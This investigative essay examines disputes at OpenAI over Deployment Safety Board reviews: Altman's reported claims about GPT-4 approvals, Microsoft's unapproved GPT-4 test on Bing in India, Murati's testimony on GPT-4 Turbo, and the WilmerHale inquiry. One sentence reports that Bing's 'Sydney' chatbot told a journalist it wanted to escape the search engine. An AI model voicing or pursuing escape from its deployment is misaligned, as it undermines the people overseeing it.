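The summary doesn't identify the three enhancements, so it is hard to judge how much was at stake. An enhancement might make a model more capable or just give customers a new way to use it, and a panel looking for serious risks would worry about some of these much more than others. If the features had been routine, a chief executive might have said that everything was approved without giving it much thought. But they were described as "controversial", and it is harder to be that casual about controversial features, because the directors would particularly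 want to know whether the panel had approved them.

It also matters little how long Toner took to check. If two of the features still lacked approval when she saw the documents, they must have lacked it when Altman spoke, unless the panel had approved them and then changed its mind. So if Hagey's account is right, Altman's statement was almost certainly false when he made it.

The account is harder to verify. It rests on insiders whom the summary doesn't name. The former directors are the most likely sources, since they heard what Altman said and one of them looked at the documents. If so, the book adds detail to Toner's claim but doesn't independently corroborate it. Toner's deposition also covers an episode involving GPT-4, so she may well have told this story under oath, but that would still be her own account. The best evidence would be the panel's records, which OpenAI and Microsoft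 presumably both have.

In April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They spoke to Altman and to more than a hundred people closely connected to him, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. They also drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). In the extracts quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, they wrote that neither set of documents contained a smoking gun. They described an accumulation of smaller complaints, for example that Altman offers two people the same job or "dissembles about safety requirements".

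That last phrase could refer to the GPT-4 approvals, but it is too general to count as confirmation. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, so notes from his time there can't be about GPT-4. If the phrase refers to the approvals, it probably comes from Sutskever's memo. Sutskever sat on the board and could have heard Altman's statement himself, which would make him a useful second witness. But he wrote the memo in 2023, the year he voted to remove Altman.

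### Whether it could have been a mistake

Altman could have been wrong about the approvals without lying. The simplest possibility is that somebody misinformed him. Staff at both companies prepared the material for the panel, and Altman may have relied on a subordinate to tell him what it had decided. He could also have mistaken a feature that OpenAI had submitted for review, or that the panel had discussed without strong objections, for one the panel had approved.

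Toner's testimony makes this kind of confusion more believable. She said the panel's methods became less slapdash while she was a director, so early on it may not always have been obvious when the panel had approved something. But the documents were clear enough for Toner, a part-time director, to work out that the panel had approved only one feature, and Altman could have asked for them before he spoke.

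A later episode in the New Yorker investigation suggests how loose speech might have produced the error. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal described Altman's plan for a chip venture that would need trillions of dollars, which is how many employees first learned of it. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Jan Leike, who led one of those teams with Sutskever, messaged him, urging him not to falsely suggest that they had approved the effort, according to the extracts in Zvi. Someone in a hurry to reassure people could describe telling a safety team about a plan as getting its approval. If Altman had that habit, he might have told the directors that the panel had approved three features when it had only heard about them.

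This would make the GPT-4 statement less sinister, but it wouldn't help Altman much against Toner's claim that the information was inaccurate and the directors could not rely on it. If he sincerely said "approved" when he meant "informed", he would still be an unreliable source about safety reviews.

There is also some reason to doubt that he lied deliberately. The statement was easy to disprove because a director could ask for the paperwork, as Toner did. A careful liar would have said something vaguer. But people tell checkable lies when they don't expect anyone to check, and part-time directors may not have asked for documents very often.

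It would help to know whether anyone had told Altman about the panel's decisions before he spoke, and how he reacted when Toner found the discrepancy. Someone who had made an honest mistake would normally correct it in front of the whole board. Altman does not seem to have given his own account of the conversation.

The mistake, if it was one, also made the features look closer to release than they were. One such error proves little about Altman's motives, but several that all made OpenAI's reviews look more complete than they were would be hard to explain as chance, so it matters whether the 2023 dispute over a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, was similar. For this incident alone, the fairest reading is probably that his statement was false and at best careless.

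### How the India test became public

The first public signs of the India test emerged independently of OpenAI's board. In February 2023 Microsoft was offering a new chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited number of users. The chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India seemed to have encountered the misbehaving chatbot months earlier. In *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, Al-Sibai credited the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with pointing this out and dated the testers' complaints to late November 2022.

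Microsoft told Semafor at the time that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". This may well be true, but it doesn't identify the model Indian users were talking to two years later. Microsoft could have started with an older model and replaced it with GPT-4 by then.

In June 2024, about a week after Toner's interview, Daniel Kokotajlo said in a New York Times story, reprinted by NZ Herald, that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024. He helped organise an open letter from current and former employees who wanted AI companies to protect whistleblowers.

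Kokotajlo added that "the board" later learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely. He meant the Deployment Safety Board, not the directors. So he was complaining that the review panel was weak, not accusing Altman of hiding the test from Toner and her colleagues.

Microsoft denied the story through its spokesperson Frank Shaw, who told The New York Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" (the newspaper's paraphrase) had reviewed and approved it.

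The mention of a predecessor is odd, because Microsoft's October 2023 policy paper dated the joint panel's processes to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through them. Perhaps the panel had changed its name or membership, and Shaw was being precise. But if a predecessor was responsible for reviewing GPT-4, Microsoft would still need to say whether that body had approved the India test.

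OpenAI did not address India in the statement that the newspaper printed. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held said that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed debate. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was unimpressed by the accusers, noting that the India allegation was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the newspaper's article and that Microsoft denied it. That was reasonable in June 2024, when the public had only a second-hand allegation and a categorical denial.

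Hagey's 2025 account presented the use of GPT-4 as fact, and the New Yorker investigation returned to it a year later. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft then reversed its denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The reversal is strong evidence, because a company has little reason to withdraw a convenient denial unless it was wrong. But Microsoft's own statement would be a better source than a short news report, and the company may have changed its account earlier than Madhyamam suggests.

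In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, told the jury in Musk's lawsuit about the test. Musk's lawyers had called her, according to Piedmont Exedra. She testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She said the model posed no huge risk, but OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she also agreed that in her "speculative opinion" the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own xAI. These concessions make her a more credible witness, since they did not help the side that had called her.

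Jacob Hilton, a former researcher whom Farrow and Marantz quoted about India, had signed Kokotajlo's open letter, so the two men may have discussed the test, and their accounts may not be independent. Even so, Campbell's testimony and Microsoft's reported reversal make it very likely that the test took place, that it used GPT-4, and that Microsoft did not have the panel's approval.

### Where the two accounts differ

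The summary of Hagey's account and the New Yorker passage quoted by Zvi agree on the main charge against Altman, that he did not tell the directors about the India test. They describe the test a little differently.

| | Hagey, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* | The New Yorker, as quoted by Zvi |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | "an early version of ChatGPT" |
| What Microsoft did | Tested it | Released it |
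| Missing step | The joint committee's approval | Completion of a required safety review |
| How a director found out | Not stated | An employee told McCauley as she left a board meeting |

The difference over the model is the most important, because Microsoft might not have needed the panel's approval for an early ChatGPT running on the older GPT-3.5. Campbell testified that the model was a version of GPT-4, and Madhyamam reported that the New Yorker investigation also identified it as one. The name "ChatGPT" was probably used because it was more familiar to general readers.

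"Released" sounds more serious than "tested", although for the members of the public involved, a test is a release. Microsoft may also have started a review that it failed to complete. These distinctions affect how flagrant the breach looks, but they don't change the basic complaint.

SarkariForms later reported McCauley as saying that Altman had wrongly claimed a legal exemption from review for GPT-4 Turbo "before its launch in India". This seems to combine the 2022 test with the separate 2023 argument about GPT-4 Turbo. A reader who relied on that version would think Altman had lied about India, but the better accounts accuse him only of not mentioning the test.

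### What Altman knew

According to the New Yorker, an employee pulled McCauley aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Hilton told the magazine that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". The passage Zvi quotes contains no reply from Altman, although the magazine's investigation includes his answers to several other allegations.

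Altman can only have withheld the information if he had it. The employee's question suggests that at least some people at OpenAI already knew about the test and considered it a violation. A chief executive would normally hear about this, particularly when it involved his company's largest investor. But such news can take time to reach a chief executive, and no public document seems to show when Altman heard.

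Madhyamam reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway, so somebody at OpenAI must have known in advance. But it also reported that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the move at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from safety staff who never told Altman, or if "leadership" meant the directors.

The reported advice may also concern a different dispute. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* recounts a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing. A general warning about the Bing chatbot would not show that Altman knew about the trial in India before the board meeting.

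If he did know, his silence was much worse than his silence about ChatGPT, because this time OpenAI's main partner had bypassed a required review. The directors would have wanted to ask whether Microsoft considered itself bound by the panel's decisions and what OpenAI had done about the breach. Campbell's point about precedents also applies here, because a low-risk model was a good opportunity to establish that nobody could skip the review. Altman might have thought a small trial too minor for a board meeting, but that view is harder to defend after many hours of briefing.

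If Altman did not know, the directors were still uninformed, but the problem was how OpenAI passed information upwards, not his candour. Toner could then fairly cite this as an example of failed oversight, but not of Altman misleading anyone.

Toner's 2024 claim was that Altman gave the board inaccurate information on "multiple occasions". The India test does not fully fit that claim, even on the version least favourable to Altman, because in that version he simply did not mention the test. It fits her later testimony better, which also covered omissions. Counting it among the 2024 occasions would require evidence that Altman also said something untrue, such as that every use of GPT-4 so far had gone through the panel.

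CryptoRank called the India deployment one of the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman. That is plausible, but it can't have been decisive by itself. If McCauley heard about the breach soon after it happened, the directors kept Altman in his job for most of a year after that.

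## GPT-4 Turbo and the disputed exemption from review

The 2023 dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board fired Altman. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman gave her false information about whether the Deployment Safety Board had to review it. Her first-hand testimony is better evidence than exists for the GPT-4 approvals, where the public account comes from unnamed insiders.

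### What Murati testified

Jurors watched Murati's video deposition on 6 May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was "telling the truth when he made that statement to you". She answered "No", according to Peters (2026) in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

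After speaking to Altman, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel. She said she found "misalignment" between the two men and that their accounts were "not the same thing". She then sent the model through the panel's review as a precaution.

Her testimony doesn't establish what Kwon said. He could have told Altman that the model needed review, that he hadn't decided, or that nobody had asked him. Altman's statement would be wrong in each case, but it would be a much worse distortion if Kwon had said the model needed review. Keach Hagey's March 2025 Wall Street Journal article was a little more definite. According to the summary in Zvi's *OpenAI #12*, the company's head lawyer denied saying what Altman had attributed to him.

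There was a reasonable argument for not reviewing GPT-4 Turbo. The panel had already approved GPT-4, and only models that crossed certain capability thresholds needed review. Someone could have believed in good faith that a cheaper version of GPT-4 didn't cross a new threshold. Even Zvi, who thinks the directors were right to fire Altman, wrote that skipping the panel was "not crazy".

But on Murati's account, instead of making that argument, Altman told her that the lawyers had settled the question. An executive in charge of safety is much less likely to dispute the lawyers' decision about an agreement with Microsoft than her boss's opinion about a model. So it mattered whether the lawyers had really made that decision, even if the model didn't need review.

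Altman may have misremembered a conversation with Kwon or relied on a different lawyer. Kwon may no longer have been general counsel during the dispute. Fortune (2023) described him as chief strategy officer when he wrote to employees the day after the firing, and OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy later asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon had been general counsel then. Sutskever couldn't remember. If Kwon had already changed jobs, somebody else in the legal department could have advised Altman without Kwon knowing. However, Sutskever's memo to the directors described the episode as a lie about "Jason's Opinion", which suggests that Altman had cited Kwon personally.

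Neither Altman nor Kwon seems to have answered this allegation in public. ABC7 News reported that Altman testified he was unaware of some specific accusations and "was not trying to deceive the board", but that doesn't address what he told Murati. Kwon's account would be more useful, since he knows what advice he gave. But he still works at OpenAI, so he has an obvious reason not to contradict his chief executive publicly, and companies normally keep their lawyers' advice confidential. His silence is therefore weak evidence for either side.

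### Whether OpenAI skipped the review

By Murati's account, the panel reviewed GPT-4 Turbo before OpenAI released it, though many readers probably believe otherwise. Before the jury heard Murati, Zvi wrote of a "decision not to go through the safety board". A year later, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, described Altman's claim that lawyers had cleared the model to bypass the panel, but left out that Murati had sent it to the panel anyway.

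Murati's word is the main evidence that the review happened. Sutskever said he didn't know when Eddy asked him whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel. Murati had some reason to say that it had, because a missed review would have reflected badly on the executive responsible for safety. Still, OpenAI has no obvious reason to disagree with her, and the panel's records could easily disprove her claim if she were wrong.

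If she is right, the procedure worked this time only because Murati checked Altman's claim with Kwon. A busier or more trusting executive might have released the model without checking. That is a weakness in a safety procedure, though less dramatic than an unreviewed release.

### The version David Schizer heard

On 7 May, the day after the jury watched Murati's deposition, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned David Schizer, the nonprofit governance expert. Molo asked him to suppose that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, because AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He also said it was unacceptable for Altman not to give the board complete and reliable information, according to The Mendocino Voice.

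In effect, Schizer answered that a board should not tolerate these things if they happened. That can be correct even if none of them did. He had not investigated the release, and his job was to explain what Molo's facts would mean for a nonprofit if Molo proved them.

Molo's first supposition conflicts with Murati's testimony. Both could be true if OpenAI released the model before reviewing it, but Murati described sending it to the panel as a precaution, which would have had little point after the release. Without the supposition that the review was missing, Molo's example describes only a false statement about legal advice. Schizer might well have condemned that too, but he was answering a different question.

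Musk's lawyers had hired Schizer, who had never testified as an expert before. He estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case so far. Parties to a lawsuit normally pay their own experts, and his opinion was hardly extreme, since few people would defend a chief executive who released an unreviewed model and lied about it. When OpenAI's lawyer brought up his lack of technical knowledge, Schizer replied that he didn't need to understand AI to know a nonprofit board's responsibilities. Local News Matters reported that the company later called three experts to rebut his testimony. The more basic problem is that Schizer had no first-hand knowledge of what happened to GPT-4 Turbo.

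### Sutskever's memos

The directors heard about the dispute through Sutskever and Murati. According to Futurism's account of Hagey's book excerpt, Sutskever made a rare call to Toner in 2023. He suggested that she talk to Murati but did not set out his own concerns. Sutskever then discussed Altman with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

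Sutskever described what followed in a deposition on 1 October 2025, published as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He compiled a memo about Altman and sent it to the three outside directors using a form of disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions about his future] disappear". The memo is 52 pages long according to both the transcript and Peters, not counting a separate memo criticising Greg Brockman that Sutskever also sent to the board.

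The safety allegation is in a section called "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the Deployment Safety Board). It is therefore fairly likely that The New Yorker was referring to GPT-4 Turbo, not the earlier GPT-4 approvals, when it described complaints that Altman "dissembles about safety requirements". Most of the other passages that came up in the deposition concern management, such as Altman setting executives against each other or telling Sutskever and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run.

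Murati supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots, including all of those in the section about the panel. These could be better evidence than anyone's memory, depending on what they contain. A message in which Altman cites the lawyers would directly prove what he said. A message from Murati describing the conversation would still be her account, although she would have written it before the firing and the lawsuit.

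When Eddy asked how much of this he had checked, Sutskever said he had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo and did not know whether discussions with Altman had really disturbed Kwon. "I got this information from Mira, and I believed it," he said. He had treated other allegations the same way. For a claim about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, he relied on Murati's account of what another executive had told her and never asked that executive. The memo suggested people the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had followed up. When Eddy asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

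Sutskever was also unsure whether Altman had opposed the review. At the time he thought he knew, but he later realised that he had only "secondhand knowledge". He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that information from others should be "an invitation for further investigation".

He admitted that he should have checked, but he did not say Murati was wrong. When Eddy asked him directly whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no. The admission is still damaging, because four people were about to dismiss a chief executive partly because of that memo. They could have asked Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, though that would have risked alerting Altman.

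Sutskever was not neutral in collecting evidence either. He had wanted to replace Altman for at least a year and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". In court on 11 May 2026, he said he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he prepared the case for about a year, while ABC7 News reported months. In the deposition, he said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and that he collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them. The reports may have combined the time he spent considering the removal with the time he spent collecting evidence.

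Some of Sutskever's interests, however, favored OpenAI, so he had little reason to help Musk win. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* valued his stake in the company at about $7 billion, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He had not been a firm ally of Toner's either. He considered her October 2023 paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he had supported removing her from the board. His testimony is therefore fairly good evidence about how he wrote the memo and what he believed, but it is no better than Murati's word as evidence of what Altman said about the lawyers.

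### Murati's view of the firing

Murati said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", and that she had wanted him to lead with clarity and not undermine her. She did not present the GPT-4 Turbo dispute as a safety scandal. According to a reporter's notes of the deposition, reproduced by Harrison Dupré, a lawyer asked Murati whether she had found Altman candid by the autumn of 2023, and she answered "not always" after a very long pause.

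Murati had been complaining about Altman's management for some time. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with him, she wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people created "chaos and churn". She asked him to bring concerns to her directly, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The document suggests that she did not invent her complaints for the lawsuit, although it predates GPT-4 Turbo by about a year.

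Yet Murati wanted Altman to remain chief executive. Khaleej Times reported that she pressed the directors for a fuller explanation of the firing and feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding that the board resign. Toner testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" after the firing and seemed uninterested in telling her staff that her conversations with the directors had helped cause it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and didn't realize that she was shaping them herself.

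Field thought that Murati's documents mostly confused her own story, but Murati may simply have believed both that Altman was sometimes dishonest with her and that dismissing him so suddenly would wreck the company. If so, her change of sides doesn't cast much doubt on what she said about GPT-4 Turbo. It may even make her more believable, because she had no need to justify a firing she had publicly opposed. However, she now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor of OpenAI, so she isn't disinterested.

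Murati's support for Altman counts against the most serious interpretation of the incident, that he was trying to slip a dangerous product past the panel. She oversaw safety and knew more about the model than the directors did, and it is unlikely that she would have campaigned for his return if she had believed this.

### A statement to an executive, not to the board

Toner complained in 2024 that Altman "gave us inaccurate information" about safety procedures, and by "us" she meant the directors. Altman made the claim about GPT-4 Turbo to Murati, and the directors heard about it afterwards from people who were accusing him of dishonesty. It can't be one of Toner's "multiple occasions" unless he repeated it to the board, and nobody appears to have testified that he did.

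It is still relevant to her wider argument about oversight, because even honest executives are a poor check on a chief executive if they get their information from him. Outside directors who doubted Altman could ask the executives below him, and Murati was the natural person to ask about a safety review. If she had believed Altman and passed on what he told her, the directors would have heard the same false information from two sources that seemed independent.

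The alleged errors in this dispute and in the GPT-4 approvals would both have made a release easier. However, if honest mistakes were equally likely to speed up or delay a release, two of them would have the same effect half the time. People are also more likely to remember and report a mistake that might have let a model avoid review than one that caused an unnecessary review. The two cases are therefore modest evidence of a habit, and the later one depends almost entirely on Murati's account until Kwon speaks or the screenshots become public.

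## The WilmerHale review

WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the firing, could probably have settled both disputes over GPT-4. Its lawyers worked for OpenAI, so they could ask for the Deployment Safety Board's records and ask Jason Kwon what he had told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo. They may have done so, but OpenAI published only about 200 words of findings, which mention neither episode and contain no ruling on whether Altman ever told the directors anything false.

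### Who ordered it and who oversaw it

The departing directors demanded the investigation as a condition of leaving, according to Ronan Farrow, one of the two New Yorker reporters, in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. A special committee of the new board, made up of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, a little over two weeks after the settlement. Adam D'Angelo, the only other director at the time, had voted to fire Altman and was a witness, so he could hardly have supervised the inquiry.

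Taylor and Summers played no part in the firing, but they owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. Altman testified in 2026 that he had been willing to return only if a new board replaced the old one, and that he wanted a "stable" board that "would work with me", The Mendocino Voice reported. Farrow described the two overseers as directors Altman had "helped install". Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said that Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella was also instrumental in choosing the new board, according to ABC7 News. Nadella described Microsoft's role as an effort to stabilise OpenAI.

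Taylor and Summers had a strong reason to hope for a quiet result. The staff revolt was only weeks old, and a public finding that Altman had lied to his directors could have restarted it. Anyone in their position would have felt that pressure, however honest, but none of this proves that they were biased.

WilmerHale finished its review in three months. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the prior board, its advisers and OpenAI executives, according to OpenAI's statement of 8 March 2024. They also briefed the special committee several times during the review. These figures don't show what the lawyers asked about. OpenAI did not name the executives they interviewed, so it is unclear whether Kwon was one of them. It also did not mention the Deployment Safety Board.

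### The published findings

WilmerHale found that "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the directors led to the firing. The phrase does not show who was at fault, since trust can break down because one person lies or because the other is too suspicious. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out the day OpenAI released the summary that the company did not explain where the loss of trust came from or how it led to a dismissal. Heath, in *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI’s board after investigation into sudden firing*, found the summary "frustratingly light on details" and thought its language was as vague as the directors' original announcement. The summary is arguably vaguer, because the directors had accused Altman of not being candid.

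WilmerHale also examined that announcement and concluded that it "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". If that is right, the former directors fired Altman because they thought he had not been candid with them, not for some hidden motive such as alarm about a secret breakthrough. The finding helps the former directors, but it doesn't show that they were right about him.

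According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". The firm also ruled out worries about how fast OpenAI was developing its technology, about its finances, and about what it had told investors, customers and partners. These findings are about the directors' motives. In what OpenAI published, the lawyers did not certify that the products were safe or the accounts in order. Gerut wrote that the review laid to rest speculation that Altman was "up to something nefarious", but it showed only that the directors had not acted on such a suspicion.

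The list of rejected motives covers statements to investors, customers and partners, but not to the directors. WilmerHale could hardly have rejected that motive, because it had accepted that the directors' complaint about candour was their real reason. The published findings therefore confirm that the directors made the accusation sincerely, but not whether it was true. Taylor, in his reply to Toner, took up the separate question of whether the findings also contradict what she later said about safety procedures.

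The lawyers were more critical of how the directors carried out the firing. According to the summary, the directors acted on an "abridged timeframe", without giving key stakeholders advance notice, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. They had expected the firing to ease "internal management challenges" and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

Later testimony supports this part of the review better than any other. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked what Murati told him about Kwon. According to Robertson and colleagues, Altman testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain why. Even Murati said that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". The directors put the general charge to Altman only after they fired him. They pressed him on a call to admit to a pattern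 of deception, and he replied, "I can't change my personality", according to people on the call whom The New Yorker interviewed and Zvi quoted.

WilmerHale's last finding was that the directors acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They were allowed to fire him but not obliged to, which would be true for a very wide range of conduct. A board can dismiss a chief executive because it dislikes his strategy, but very few things, such as a serious crime, would require it to. Gerut took the firm to mean that the board should not have fired Altman, but the summary does not include that conclusion. The finding could apply to a chief executive who had misled his directors about a safety review or to one who had done nothing wrong.

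So the published text does not show whether the lawyers thought Altman had been honest with the board. They may have concluded that everything he told the board was true. They may have found honest mistakes, or lies that they did not think serious enough to force him out. They may also never have decided whether he was honest.

People have sometimes also credited WilmerHale with the board's conclusion. Heath wrote that the firm's work led to the conclusion that Altman and Brockman "are the right leaders for OpenAI", but Taylor was giving the directors' view, which he said was unanimous. Since three new outside directors joined only that day, the unanimous board may have consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. D'Angelo's agreement carries some weight because he had earlier voted to remove Altman. But in March, endorsing Altman's return also meant standing by a settlement D'Angelo had already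 accepted.

Altman rejoined the board on the same day. *OpenAI The Board Expands* called him "one very solid vote for Sam Altman". The board he had rejoined could decide whether to publish more of the findings about him.

### What else happened that day

Along with the findings, OpenAI promised new corporate governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and more board committees, including one on mission and strategy. These reforms may reflect what the lawyers had seen, though companies often adopt such measures after a crisis, whatever the investigators find. A stronger conflict policy would make sense if WilmerHale had been uneasy about Altman's outside interests. The hotline would give employees another way to report what their managers had not passed on.

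None of the listed reforms required anyone to tell the directors what the Deployment Safety Board had decided. This may be because OpenAI had already promised in its Preparedness Framework to keep the directors informed of safety decisions, or because the reviewers did not treat reporting on safety as a problem.

On a video call with reporters, Altman said he was "pleased this whole thing is over", Heath reported. He also apologised over a former director whose conduct he had thought was damaging the company, but would not elaborate. He probably meant Toner and her research paper, although Heath did not quote him naming her. The published findings do not mention that quarrel, so either WilmerHale thought it unimportant or OpenAI left it out.

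### Oral findings

WilmerHale gave its findings in oral briefings and wrote no report, according to Farrow and Marantz in The New Yorker. Toner and McCauley had apparently assumed that a report existed, since they complained in May 2024, nearly two years before the article, that OpenAI had not released it. Their assumption was reasonable because OpenAI had released a "summary of findings", which suggested a longer document.

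In The Verge interview, Farrow said that many legal experts he had consulted found this extraordinary and that many people at OpenAI were shocked. He compared the review with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, which led to hundreds of published pages. The only thing published about the OpenAI review was a press release of about 800 words, and about half of it covers new directors and governance rather than the review.

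Other outlets, such as Tech Brew, have repeated that no written report exists, but they got this from The New Yorker and don't independently corroborate it. Altman's response to the magazine is better support. He said he believed that every director who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings, which would be a strange answer if they could have read a report. Even without a report, the lawyers presumably kept notes of their dozens of interviews.

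In the passage Zvi quoted, a person with direct knowledge of the situation told the magazine that Altman's answer was "an absolute, outright lie". Farrow thought the answer appeared to be untrue but allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. That is possible, because the briefings were about Altman and he should not have been organising them. The accuser is anonymous, but Farrow also mentioned board members who complained that a briefing "should have happened", which suggests that some of them never had one. OpenAI's statement of March 2024 describes briefings to the special committee and attributes "knowledge of the review's findings" to that committee, but it doesn't indicate how much the other directors heard.

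If later directors never heard the review's results, they began supervising Altman without knowing what the investigators had learned about his candour, even though Taylor and Summers could have told them in an hour.

### The complaint about scope

Critics also argue that WilmerHale investigated the wrong things. According to Zvi's account of the New Yorker investigation, Altman got Taylor and Summers to drop the promised inquiry into his past behaviour. Zvi says they focused instead on narrow allegations of possible crimes and wanted a way to "acquit" him. He concluded that WilmerHale's review was "mostly fake".

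This is a hostile commentator's paraphrase, and it conflicts with OpenAI's description. The company wrote that WilmerHale evaluated the management and governance issues that people had raised with the prior board, and others that the firm found itself. By that description, the review was fairly broad and should have covered the GPT-4 Turbo section of Sutskever's memo. The lawyers also reconstructed the directors' motives and judged their announcement, so they were doing more than looking for crimes.

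Still, the two accounts can be partly reconciled. Lawyers can read a whole file and answer only the question their client asked. OpenAI published an answer to whether Altman's conduct mandated removal, but not to the much broader question of whether he misled the board, and about what. The engagement letter, which normally sets out the work a law firm will do for its client, would show what Taylor and Summers asked for, but OpenAI has not published it.

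### The case for the review

WilmerHale is a large and respected firm, as Farrow acknowledged, and it would risk its reputation by inventing findings. It had access to far more internal documents than any journalist and could question people on both sides within months of the firing, before anyone had testified in Musk's lawsuit. Because the firm was acting for OpenAI, it could probably also see confidential legal advice, including anything Kwon or his colleagues had written about GPT-4 Turbo.

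The results were also more balanced than "mostly fake" implies. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had described their reasons accurately and acted within their powers. A firm that only wanted to please Altman would have had little reason to reach that conclusion and could have called the firing improper instead.

A company can have ordinary legal reasons for keeping findings oral. It can lose the legal protection for its lawyers' advice by sharing it with outsiders, and opponents in a lawsuit will try to obtain any written report. OpenAI had good reason to expect lawsuits, and Musk sued that same year. A written report might also have exposed witnesses. Sutskever and Murati still worked at OpenAI in March 2024, and both had said damaging things about Altman, who was once again their boss. Enron and WorldCom are also imperfect comparisons, because they were public companies whose shareholders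 had lost fortunes, while OpenAI was privately held.

These reasons explain the lack of a written report better than they explain the rest. OpenAI could have said publicly whether the lawyers thought Altman had misled the board, without naming a witness or releasing a document. It disclosed several of their other conclusions, including some about the directors' state of mind. Confidentiality also doesn't prevent new directors from being briefed, since they are normally entitled to hear advice given to their board.

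Secrecy may also have hurt Altman, if he was in the right. In 2026 he was still explaining his role in the OpenAI Startup Fund, one of Toner's examples. Robertson and colleagues reported that he told the jury he had held the position temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received money from the fund. WilmerHale may well have checked this two years earlier. If the lawyers cleared him, OpenAI could have said so and spared him an embarrassing question.

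### The trial and after

Shivon Zilis said under oath that she was concerned that directors who had voted to remove Altman had been "expelled". According to Robertson and colleagues, she found it "more concerning than anything else" that the firm hired to investigate had not told the public what really happened. She blamed the wrong party, since a law firm can't publish its client's confidential business without permission, and the decision belonged to OpenAI. She also had no inside knowledge of the inquiry, having left the board before the firing. But her basic point doesn't depend on trusting her, because anyone can read the summary and see how little it explains.

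Taylor would have been a much better witness on this subject. He testified on 11 May 2026, but press coverage seems to have focused on other things. DW, for example, reported his comments on a takeover offer from a group led by Musk's company xAI. If a lawyer asked him what WilmerHale had told the special committee, newspapers do not appear to have reported his answer.

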